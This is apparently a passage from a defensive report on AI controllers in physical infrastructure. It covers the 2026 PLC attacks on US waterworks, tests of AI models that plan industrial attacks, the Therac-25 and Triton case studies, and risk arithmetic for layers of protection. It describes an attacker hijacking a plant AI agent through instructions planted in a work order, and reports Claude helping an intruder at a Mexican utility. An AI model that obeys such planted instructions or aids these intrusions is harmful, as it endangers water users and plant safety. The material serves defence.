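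Each waterworks would still have to confirm those limits and ensure that every command passes through the checker. If a maintenance laptop can send commands straight to the valve, the proof does not protect the tank. The proof also does not ensure that the level reading is correct, so a small waterworks that saves money on verification might do best to spend it on a second, independent sensor.

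## The 2026 attacks on American water systems

A command checker protects a tank only while the tank's controller runs the program the owner loaded. In 2026, attackers tampered with programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at American waterworks and in other sectors, and rewrote the programs on some of them. AI was not running these plants, but owners would be attaching it to equipment like this. The attacks showed that outsiders could easily reach some of that equipment.

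### From the April warning to the July attacks

On 7 April 2026, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five other federal bodies published *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). They warned that a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting PLCs since at least March. The victims were in local government, water and energy, and some suffered operational disruption and financial losses.

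The agencies updated the warning on 22 July. By then the FBI had found an altered program on one victim's controller. The program still ran the equipment but overrode the instructions that kept the plant within safe limits. The agencies also found that attackers had disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns and falsified the readings on operators' screens. A plant in that state could become dangerous without any warning to its operators. FirstEnergy's operators were in a similar position in 2003, though in their case a software fault had silenced the alarms.

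These attacks are a problem for anyone who relies on a PLC to contain an AI system. Any rule that makes the PLC reject absurd setpoints is part of its program, and the attackers were changing programs.

A wave of attacks on water systems followed in the last week of July. CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026) reported that they affected more than 30 community systems in Minnesota. One was in Plymouth, a suburb of Minneapolis, according to McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). On 30 July, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July.

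The attackers locked operators out of their controllers. Some utilities could no longer monitor their equipment, and some could no longer control it. The effects included flooding and loss of water pressure. In an alert the same day, CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

Losing water pressure is a health risk as well as an inconvenience, because pressure keeps untreated groundwater from seeping into cracked pipes. When pressure drops, towns tell people to boil their water before anyone knows whether it is contaminated. Officials reported no evidence that any drinking water had become unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*.

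In late August, CISA gave its first national figure, reporting that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) calls these utilities, but CISA counted systems, and one utility can have several. The figure also covers targeting, so it does not show how often attackers got in. CISA added that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. That is a fair description of the country as a whole, but some residents had to boil their water.

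### Who was responsible

Officials have attributed only part of this activity to anyone:

| Activity in 2026 | Who officials hold responsible | AI use in the official notices |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with PLCs in local government, water and energy since March | A group affiliated with Iran | None mentioned |
| Attacks on waterworks in at least seven states from 27 July | Nobody publicly, though investigators suspect Iran | None mentioned |
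| Probing of Siemens PLCs, described in August | Nobody named | AI-generated scripts |

The suspicion about the July attacks comes from officials who spoke to reporters. Investigators thought Iranian hackers were probably behind the Minnesota attacks, according to SEJ's *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems* (2026). However, *Recent Cyber Attacks on U.S. Water Systems*, from the National Rural Water Association and CISA, described attribution as pending and noted that the timing coincided with the campaign described in April.

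Timing is fairly weak evidence, because public warnings about exposed controllers could have attracted other attackers. The methods only partly match, since the July attackers mostly locked operators out, whereas the Iranian-affiliated group altered programs and displays. But at least one July victim also found altered programs at several of its sites. Iran may well be responsible, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

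### What AI contributed

The clearest official evidence of AI use is in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which the National Security Agency, CISA and three other agencies published on 19 August. Attackers were using AI to write scripts aimed at Siemens controllers and disguising the scripts as monitoring tools. The agencies report no damage from the scripts, and think the attackers were mainly studying their targets and developing their abilities so that they could cause disruption later. The agencies believe AI dramatically reduces the time and expertise such work takes, but give no figures.

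The scripts are not enough to establish that AI helped with the July attacks. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) links them to the water attacks through the type of device involved, but the scripts targeted Siemens equipment, while the FBI had seen the late-July attacks only on controllers made by Rockwell Automation. The Iranian-affiliated group has targeted both makes, so the same people could be behind the scripts and the attacks, but none of the agencies has said so.

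The experts Sabin interviewed describe a smaller role for AI. Attackers still get in through the same weaknesses as before, but they need less time to understand specialised equipment. In the past they might have had to buy a controller or work through its manuals to learn how it worked.

Frenos, which sells security for industrial systems, tried to measure how much AI can help attackers. It gave 10 models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to a given objective. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts to produce a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of those attempts, while three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign model with downloadable weights succeeded 36.2% of the time,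 and the best American one 5.2%.

Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the tests or tell who has access to the three best ones. A good plan is far from a successful attack, since a real intruder would have to gather the information that Frenos supplied. Its researchers used a fairly simple setup, though, and better tools might have raised the scores. Frenos benefits if utilities find the results alarming, so independent tests are useful.

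In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks. One was an office network that took 32 steps to attack, and the other was an industrial control system that took seven. Each tenfold increase in computing power brought roughly the same amount of progress, and the institute saw no sign of this levelling off. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest test network the institute had built.

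AI models have also moved real equipment in a laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests by Booz Allen, a US government contractor that also sells cybersecurity services. The models met every objective in eight industrial scenarios, and in one case got from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude could help develop attack strategies against PLCs that water utilities use.

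### Does an attacker need to understand the plant?

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues that physical damage has stayed rare because getting into a controller doesn't give attackers the knowledge to cause serious damage with it. The article draws on a review by the security company Kaspersky of roughly 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary intrusions into office systems, and only a handful reached machinery.

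Two cases illustrate the difference. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder who evidently understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. A program called ZionSiphon targeted Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, but the part meant to affect the equipment was unfinished, and a coding error made the program delete itself before reaching that part.

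The July attacks seem to fit this pattern too. Locking an operator out takes no knowledge of water chemistry but can still leave a town without water pressure. Causing a lasting shortage or making people ill would usually take more understanding of the plant.

But language models can supply some of that understanding. An intruder who broke into the municipal water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, was looking for data to steal until Claude identified the gateway to the utility's industrial network as a valuable target. Claude's most useful contribution was to explain what the gateway was. The intruder then had Claude try to get through, but the utility's passwords were strong enough to stop it. Dragos, which examined the case, found no evidence that the intruder saw anything behind the gateway.

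The need for general engineering knowledge is therefore becoming a weaker barrier to attackers. They still need details of the particular plant, such as which pump feeds which tank and how much chlorine a dosing pump can deliver. Even these details may not be secret. The Iranian-affiliated group copied programs from its victims' controllers, and a control program reveals much about the process it runs. A dosing pump too small to poison anyone is a better safeguard because it works however much the attacker knows.

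### What the defences do and what they cost

Many of the controllers attacked in July were connected directly to cellular modems. A small utility might install a modem so that an operator can check a distant well without driving there. CISA warned that operators, vendors and contractors had installed modems that nobody had documented, so even a well-run utility could have a connection it didn't know about.

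The most urgent measure is to remove controllers from the open internet. Operators who need remote access can log in to a separate gateway, which checks their identity before connecting them to the plant. The utility has to pay for the gateway and its upkeep, or else have staff drive to sites more often. CISA scans utilities' internet connections for free, but routine scans may miss an undocumented modem, so staff also need to visit each site and see what is plugged in. Replacing default passwords takes only staff time.

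Some controllers also have a physical switch that blocks remote changes to their programs. Using it is free, but someone must visit the site whenever the program needs an update. Staff have to check the program before they turn the switch, or they may lock in an attacker's version.

Segmentation divides a network into zones and controls which computers can communicate across the boundaries. A small waterworks could put a firewall between its office and its PLCs, and let only one engineering laptop program the PLCs. An intruder who took over the billing computer would then also have to get past the firewall to reach them. The equipment can be simple, but the firewall rules need upkeep, and a contractor in a hurry may make a temporary exception to them that stays in place for years.

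A one-way gateway is stricter because its hardware lets data leave the plant but provides no path back. Office staff can see the chlorine readings but cannot change the dose. However, nobody can control or repair the plant through it. A utility that relies on a contractor to fix faults remotely would have to pay for more site visits or keep a second connection, which would need its own protection.

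Network monitoring records traffic and raises an alarm when something unusual happens. The agencies that warned about the Siemens scripts recommend looking for configuration changes that have no matching work order. Monitoring can reveal an intruder the other measures missed, and the records help investigators afterwards. It is probably the hardest of these measures for a small utility to sustain, because someone has to read the alarms. At a waterworks with two operators, an alarm during the night may go unread until morning.

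Offline backups are much cheaper. The utility keeps a clean copy of each controller's program and settings on a disconnected disk and practises restoring it. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026), from the water sector's information-sharing centre, advises utilities to hold their own copy rather than leave the only one with the contractor who set up the system. The FBI and EPA found that several victims had similar network setups supplied by third parties. If 30 towns used the same contractor and attackers locked them all out on one morning, most would have to wait for the contractor to get to them.

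Staff can also compare a clean copy of the program with the one running on the controller to find alterations, even if the controller kept no useful log. But a backup made after the attack may contain the attacker's changes, so engineers need to check each copy before relying on it.

### Running the water by hand

The FBI and EPA found that the harm to each utility depended partly on whether it could switch to manual operation. They advise utilities to practise operating manually, because restoring a controller can take longer than a town can go without water.

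Manual operation takes a lot of labour. A post staffed around the clock needs 168 hours of work a week, or

$$\frac{168}{40} = 4.2$$

people working 40 hours each, before anyone falls ill or takes a holiday. A works with three operators might manage this for a few days on overtime, but it would struggle for a month.

Stored water reduces the work of running a water system by hand. If a water tower holds 1,000 cubic metres and the town uses 50 an hour, a full tower lasts 20 hours. An operator can drive to the pump, run it by hand until the tower is full, and leave. A treatment plant on a river that turns muddy in storms is harder to run this way, because someone must keep testing the water and adjusting the chemicals. Drills should therefore cover bad weather and nights.

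Even the cheapest security measures take staff time and money that small utilities need for other work. Many operators are short of both, and testing or upgrading a system can interrupt water service. The EPA tried to require basic precautions but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

At the end of August, the White House launched a pilot scheme in Texas called Project Watershed 250. It will stress-test utilities over six months and could become a national model, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *White House launches water cybersecurity pilot in Texas*. The tests should run until about the end of February 2027 if they started promptly. They will be more useful if, besides looking for exposed equipment, they include restoring a controller from the utility's own backup and running the plant by hand for several days.

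Support for this emphasis on recovery is growing. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues that keeping services running should be a central aim of American AI security policy. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The group's industry would gain from some of the spending it recommends, but practising a shutdown and keeping a disk in a locked cabinet cost little.

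### If an AI agent already has access

Most measures against the July attackers work by blocking unauthorized access. But an attacker could direct an AI agent that already has a valid password and a permitted connection by putting malicious instructions in a work order, without connecting to the plant's network. Disconnecting the controllers from the internet would not prevent this. If the agent uses a hosted model, the plant would also need a new outside connection to that model.

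Segmentation would still help by limiting what the agent can reach. An agent that schedules pumps at the eastern wells needs no path to the controller that doses chlorine. A one-way gateway would go further by letting the agent read live data and show its advice on an office screen, while requiring a person to enter any change at the plant. A hijacked agent could still give bad advice but could not carry it out itself. The gateway would also rule out the kind of direct control K-water uses, so it suits advisory systems best.

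Network monitoring would be much less reliable because the agent's commands would look like normal traffic. Even the check for a matching work order could fail if the agent can create work orders. The owner would need to keep approvals in a separate system that the agent can read but not edit.

The physical switch would stop the agent from rewriting a controller's program, whatever passwords it had. The agent could still change setpoints, which operators have to adjust during normal work, but any limits fixed in the program would remain in force. A small waterworks could therefore protect a command checker from the system it checks fairly cheaply. Offline backups would also work, provided the agent can't write to the disk and a person verifies each copy.

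Manual operation would help no matter how an attacker had subverted the agent, as long as the staff still practise it. Keeping up that practice may be hardest for a utility that bought the agent because it couldn't find enough operators. Its drills should include switching the agent off and checking that no queued commands still reach the pumps.

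## Therac-25, where software replaced hardware interlocks

Physical protection, such as an undersized pump at a waterworks, works even if all the software is wrong. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that hospitals used in the 1980s, shows what can happen when a manufacturer replaces physical protection with software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. The machine contained no AI, and nobody attacked it. An older model, the Therac-20, had one of the same software faults but also had hardware protection, and the fault hurt no one.

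Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the case in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators. There was never an official investigation (Leveson, *Medical Devices*), so some of what follows relies on how the manufacturer, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), described its own software.

### How the machine and its interlocks worked

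The Therac-25 could treat patients in two ways. For shallow tumours, it fired electrons at the patient, and magnets spread the narrow beam to a safe strength. For deeper tumours, it fired electrons at a target that produced X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped filter. The filter absorbed so much of the X-ray beam that this treatment needed an electron current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did.

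A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. Its third position held a mirror and an ordinary light that showed the operator where the beam would land. The beam was never supposed to come on in that position. The basic danger was that a strong beam would come on while the turntable was in the wrong place.

A simple hardware interlock can prevent this. Suppose the circuit that powers the X-ray beam runs through a switch, and the turntable presses the switch closed only when the filter is in place. When the turntable is anywhere else, the circuit is open and the beam stays off, whatever the computer commands. A broken wire would also open the circuit and stop the machine.

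The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam. Its computer only made the machine more convenient to use. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and left out some of this hardware. That single computer moved the turntable, checked its position and turned on the beam.

The advantage of a separate interlock is that two things have to go wrong before it lets a patient come to harm:

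$$P(\text{overdose}) = P(\text{dangerous command}) \times P(\text{interlock fails when needed})$$

If the software gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 treatments and the hardware interlock independently fails one time in 1,000, the patient's risk per treatment is one in 10 million. Without the interlock, it is one in 10,000. The benefit disappears if the same fault can cause both the dangerous command and the interlock's failure, for example because the interlock relies on the computer's record of where the turntable is.

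### Six overdoses

A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The doses below are estimates, because hospitals that later simulated the faults measured very different amounts.

| Date and place | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
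| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November | Unknown, possibly the counter |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower | Survived with a minor disability | Unknown |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months | Quick editing |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks | Quick editing |
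| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Already terminally ill; died in April of complications from the overdose | The counter |

### An edit within eight seconds

The Therac-25's program ran several tasks at once, and they exchanged information through shared variables. At Tyler, this led to an overdose as follows:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and moved the cursor to the command line at the bottom of the screen, which told the program that the entry was complete.
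2. One task read the mode, chose the beam settings for X-rays and began setting the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electron, and returned to the command line before the eight seconds were over.
4. Another task read the corrected mode and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The first task finished with the magnets without registering the edit, so the beam settings were still those for X-rays.
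6. The operator turned on the beam, and a current meant for X-rays reached the patient without passing through the target or the filter.

The programmer had designed the task to check for edits while it set the magnets, but only while a flag was on. The program turned the flag off after the first of several short delays, so the task missed any later edits. The completion signal was also faulty, because it showed only that the cursor had reached the command line at some point, and the operator might have moved it since.

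Programmers call this a race condition, in which the result depends on which task acts first. Another race condition silenced FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003.

The operator had little chance of noticing the error. The screen showed the electron mode she had chosen, and the dense beam overwhelmed the instrument that measured the dose, so the reading was very low. In March 1986 the screen showed 6 units delivered out of 202, with the message "Malfunction 54". She pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did when the machine paused, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up to find help. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

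The fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the March accident, and AECL's engineers then tested it for a day without reproducing the error. After the April accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. He practised until he could produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer still couldn't reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

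### A counter that rolled over to zero

The fault behind the last Yakima accident was even simpler. While the machine was getting ready, the program ran a set-up routine several hundred times. The program checked the turntable's position only if a variable named Class3 was not zero.

The routine could have stored a 1 in Class3 on each pass. Instead, it added 1 to the existing value. Class3 occupied a single byte of memory, which can hold numbers only from 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 brought it back to zero. After $n$ passes its value was

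$$\text{Class3} = n \bmod 256$$

The program therefore skipped the check on every 256th pass. In January 1987, an operator put the turntable in the light position to line up the patient and gave the "set" command at the moment Class3 was zero. The program did not detect that the turntable was still in the light position. When the operator turned on the beam, it struck the mirror and scattered onto the patient.

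Tests could easily miss this fault. If a tester gave the command at random moments, at most one attempt in 256 would come when Class3 was zero, so 100 attempts would have at least a 68% chance of missing the fault. AECL corrected it by storing a fixed value in Class3. But Leveson and Turner explain that this error was different from the one at Tyler, so correcting only one would have left patients exposed to the other.

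### The same fault on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, wondered whether the Therac-20 had the editing fault too. The centre used its Therac-20 for teaching, and the machine's fuses and circuit breakers tripped as often as three times a week when a new class arrived, then stopped tripping for months. Borger found that beginners edited the settings in unusual ways, and that some of these edits triggered the same error as at Tyler. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance.

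The comparison between the Therac-20 and the Therac-25 is unusually good evidence for hardware interlocks because Borger could show what stopped the beam on the Therac-20, so the argument doesn't depend on luck. However, the machines differed in other ways, and the comparison covers only the editing fault.

The interlocks also hid the fault. Fuses had been blowing since the centre acquired its Therac-20, and nobody had connected this with the software. AECL had reused routines from that machine in the Therac-25, which lacked the same circuits. An owner should therefore investigate why an interlock trips, even when it has worked and nobody is hurt.

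### Why the faults took so long to find

More than 19 months passed between the first overdose and the last. AECL treated the software's past use as evidence of its safety, although part of that use was on machines with better hardware protection. One programmer had written the software over several years, with little documentation. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that it had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then clarified that this meant 2,700 hours of use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let AECL sell the machine under a procedure that required the company to show only that it was as safe and effective as an existing product.

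AECL's 1983 risk analysis left out software errors because the company assumed that testing had reduced them. The analysis listed a probability of $10^{-11}$ that the computer would select the wrong energy and $4 \times 10^{-9}$ that it would select the wrong mode, but the company gave no justification for either number. In *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson writes that such estimates had preceded every software accident she had studied in 30 years, and had convinced managers that the accident couldn't happen.

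The error messages were almost useless. The operator's manual did not explain the malfunction codes, and Malfunction 54 turned out to mean that the dose was either too high or too low. Operators also saw such messages often, and one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. At Hamilton, the operator pressed the key to proceed four times because the screen showed that the patient had received no dose.

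Reports of injuries did not reach the people who needed them. The law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report accidents to the FDA. When the physicist at Marietta asked whether the machine could fire an unspread electron beam, AECL replied that it could not. AECL later told Yakima and Tyler that it knew of no similar injuries, although it had already investigated the Hamilton accident. The hospitals also lacked their own records. At Marietta, the printout of treatment data was switched off, and the machine had too little memory for an audit log.

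AECL's most damaging mistake was probably its repair after the Hamilton accident. It blamed a small switch that signalled the turntable's position, although it could not make the switch fail. It redesigned the switches and claimed that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Staff at Yakima had this claim in writing when their first injured patient developed striped burns, so they looked for causes other than the machine and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes.

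In September 1985, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic had recommended a better repair, a separate device to verify the turntable's position without the computer. Canada's regulator requested one in November. AECL did not install one, and 16 months after the consultant's report, the beam came on at Yakima with the turntable in the wrong position.

In February 1987, American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine. The final repairs included the position device, an interlock that kept the beam off in the light position, and a circuit that cut the beam after a single excessive pulse. The old software had waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds.

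### What interlocks cannot do

Hardware interlocks can fail too. While investigating the Hamilton accident, AECL found that one broken connection could make the turntable's position ambiguous, and that its locking pin could engage in the wrong place. AECL later mixed up the high and low signals when it described the new interlock circuit to the FDA. Interlocks also need maintenance and regular tests, and staff may bypass one that often stops their work unnecessarily.

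An interlock also doesn't protect against a hazard its designers didn't consider. Users complained that the Therac-25 sometimes delivered 10% to 30% too little radiation, which could leave a tumour alive. A circuit that cuts off excessive pulses would not detect these underdoses. Leveson argues that almost all software accidents come from flawed requirements, and that the software does what its designers asked for. Designers who misunderstand a hazard may well leave it out of both the software requirements and the interlocks.

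Software can catch errors that a simple switch can't. The Therac-25 compared the settings an operator had made by hand with the prescription, and refused treatment if they differed. This presumably prevented some mistakes, though nobody counted them. Leveson and Turner therefore accept software in dangerous machines, but they object to making it solely responsible for safety and to removing standard interlocks when adding computer control.

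### Which lessons apply to AI controllers

This advice applies well to AI because an interlock's designer has to understand the equipment but not the controller. A float switch protects a water tank equally well whether the controller is a faulty 1980s program or a neural network.

The warning about reused software also applies to AI models. Suppose a model doses chlorine for three years at a waterworks whose pump is too small to reach a harmful level. Its clean record is weak evidence that it would be safe at a plant with a larger pump, since the small pump may have kept its mistakes from causing harm. Before moving the model, engineers should examine the commands it gave as well as the quality of the treated water.

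An AI controller would be harder to investigate and correct than the Therac-25. The Therac-25's program was small and fixed, and ran on a computer with 32K of memory. Hager could reproduce the fault by repeating the operator's keystrokes, and AECL could correct the counter by changing how the program set one variable. An AI supplier may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates, and retraining a model to remove one error can introduce others.

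The Therac-25 accidents also depended on bad luck. An attacker who knew about the eight-second window could have exploited it every time, so a low failure rate in normal use is weak evidence of safety under attack. A hardwired interlock would keep the beam off even during an attack, but many industrial safety systems are programmable, and the Triton attackers targeted one.

AI controllers may also be able to cause harm in far more ways than a turntable in the wrong position can, and a switch cannot detect some of them, such as postponing a sensor check. Software that checks commands can enforce more limits than a switch can, but it can also have faults, so owners still need hardware interlocks for the worst physical hazards.

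AECL eventually used a similar principle to decide where to add interlocks. An outside consultant found no errors in the code that spread the electron beam and selected its energy, but the code was too complex for the inspection to give much confidence. AECL added interlocks for those functions because a malfunction could seriously harm a patient. Most neural networks are much harder to inspect than that code, so an owner who applied the same principle to an AI controller would need an interlock wherever a wrong command could kill someone.

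## Triton, an attack on a plant's safety system

A refinery has too many hazards for engineers to guard each one with a simple switch, so many of its interlocks run on separate computers. In 2017, attackers put malicious software, later named Triton, on these computers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down automatically and nobody was hurt, partly because the attackers made a mistake. Triton involved no AI, but it reached the kind of equipment owners would rely on to prevent an accident if an AI controller went wrong.

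### How a safety instrumented system works

Suppose a vessel normally runs at a pressure of 8 bar, and the plant's ordinary control system keeps it there by adjusting the feed. If the pressure reaches 9 bar, a separate sensor, controller and shut-off valve cut the feed without human approval. Engineers call this separate equipment a safety instrumented system.

An international standard, IEC 61508, sorts such systems into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how likely they are to fail when needed. IEC 61511 applies the same levels to chemical plants, refineries and similar sites. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the ranges:

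| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

These figures apply to systems that have to act no more than about once a year. For systems that act more often or continuously, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead.

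A system's level depends partly on how often staff test it. A shut-off valve can seize in the open position, and nobody will know until the plant needs it. If valves seize at a rate of $\lambda$ per year and staff test them every $T$ years, the chance that a valve is stuck at any given moment is roughly

$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

where PFD stands for probability of failure on demand. At a rate of 0.01 a year, annual tests give 0.005, which is within SIL 2. If staff test the same valve every four years, the figure is 0.02 and the valve is good enough only for SIL 1.

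### Multiplying the layers

Plants use more than one layer of protection, and engineers commonly use layers-of-protection analysis to work out whether they have enough. *Understanding IPL Boundaries* (Dowell, 2018) dates the method to the early 1990s. Engineers take one cause and one accident, list the independent layers that could stop the cause from leading to the accident, and multiply the layers' chances of failure.

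Suppose a fault drives the vessel's pressure up once in ten years. An operator should see the alarm and cut the feed, but fails to do so one time in ten, which HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats as typical for a well-designed system. The safety system fails one time in 100. Finally, a relief valve should let the excess gas out, and it also fails one time in 100. That is the screening value in a handbook from AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, although published estimates run from one in 10 to one in 100,000. The vessel then bursts this often per year:

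$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001$$

This is one accident in a million years, which most people would accept. Now suppose an attacker gets into the plant's computers once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. The attacker raises the pressure through the control system, shows the operator a normal reading and disables the safety system. Only the relief valve, which has no computer, is left:

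$$0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$$

That is five accidents in 10,000 years, or 500 times the first figure. Nobody knows the rate of such attacks, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Attacks would have to be rarer than one in 10,000 years to add less risk than the ordinary fault, and no plant owner could show that they are that rare. A more reliable safety system hardly helps. Upgrading it so that it fails one time in 1,000 makes the ordinary accident ten times rarer but doesn't make the attack less likely to succeed.

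The first sum went wrong because multiplying the chances in this way is correct only if the layers fail independently. For any two layers,

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ fail}) = P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ fails, given that } A \text{ has failed})$$

The last term is B's ordinary failure rate if the failures are unrelated, but it is close to 1 if one intruder controls both layers.

Engineers knew about shared causes of failure long before Triton. Two safety controllers may lose power together, or the same technician may calibrate both wrongly. Suppose each fails one time in 100. If their failures were independent, both would fail together one time in 10,000. If 5% of the failures come from a shared cause, both fail together about six times in 10,000. HSE recommends separate power supplies, wiring and maintenance, and different technologies or manufacturers, to keep that share small.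 Dowell warns that an organisation that misjudges where one layer of protection ends and another begins is "deluding itself" about its risk. But these methods were meant for accidents, in which shared causes are fairly rare, and an attacker deliberately looks for them. Since 2016, IEC 61511 has required owners to assess security risks to their safety systems.

AI could make a plant's layers of protection less independent even without an attacker. If a plant uses one AI agent to write both its control program and its safety program, a misunderstanding about the vessel may end up in both. If the operator also asks an assistant built on the same model whether the pressure looks right, the operator's check, a third layer, could fail for the same reason. An owner can reduce this risk by having different people or tools write the safety program.

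### What happened in Saudi Arabia

The US government's Idaho National Laboratory names the victim as Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea, in its *Case Study* (2022). E&E News, which investigated the attack in 2019, also names Petro Rabigh. No company has confirmed that it was the victim, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* by Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022).

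The attackers were in the company's office network by May 2017 at the latest. From there they moved into the operations network, which ran the plant, and then to the safety controllers. The plant had not taken two ordinary precautions that would have made this much harder. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* cites findings by Dragos that the plant had connected its safety system to the operations network, against standard advice. Each controller also had a physical key switch, and someone had left it in the "program" position, which allows engineers to load new software. E&E News reports that the attackers could overwrite only the controllers left in that position.

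In early June, one safety controller shut down part of the plant for no apparent reason. Specialists from the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, tested it on site and in their laboratory but found nothing very unusual. The plant's operator treated the shutdown as a mechanical fault and restarted after a week. The attackers kept their access for another two months. Like the staff who reset the fuses on an older relative of the Therac-25, the plant's engineers had a protection that worked but hadn't found out why it was needed.

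At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six safety controllers shut the plant down. Staff in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. Bugs in the malware had caused a check to fail when a controller's duplicate processors compared their programs. The controllers were designed to stop the plant after a failed check. If they had been designed to keep running, the attackers' mistake would not have caused a shutdown.

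The plant was down for ten days. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, which looks low because E&E News reports company sales of more than $9 billion a year, or roughly $250 million every ten days. E&E News also reports that only part of the complex went offline, which may explain some of the difference.

It is uncertain how close the plant came to a disaster. Triton gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response, described the worst case as a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide or an explosion. For either to happen, something would have had to push the process into danger while the safety system was disabled. By the earlier calculation, if the attackers had disabled the safety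 system and waited for an ordinary fault, the risk would have been 100 times normal for as long as they stayed. They did not have to wait for a fault, because they had also reached the plant's control system. It is unknown whether they meant to use it. People close to the investigation thought the attackers wanted to keep their access and had shut the plant down by accident.

The attack was difficult to investigate, and three outside companies took several months to understand it. The attackers deleted some of their tools once they realised they had been detected, and investigators had to distinguish Triton from other malware at the plant. According to the FBI, the attackers later broke into a file server to read about the plant's response, so they may also have learned from the investigation.

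The American government blames a Russian state laboratory, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, and imposed sanctions on it in October 2020. In March 2022 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer there, on charges including conspiracy to damage an energy facility. A week later, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin's War* (2022) announced sanctions on Gladkikh and two of the institute's leaders.

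These are still allegations, and the institute's development centre had described its research as defensive. The indictment also alleges that the group researched similar American refineries in 2018 and tried but failed to break into their owner's computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns Targeting Critical Infrastructure Worldwide*.

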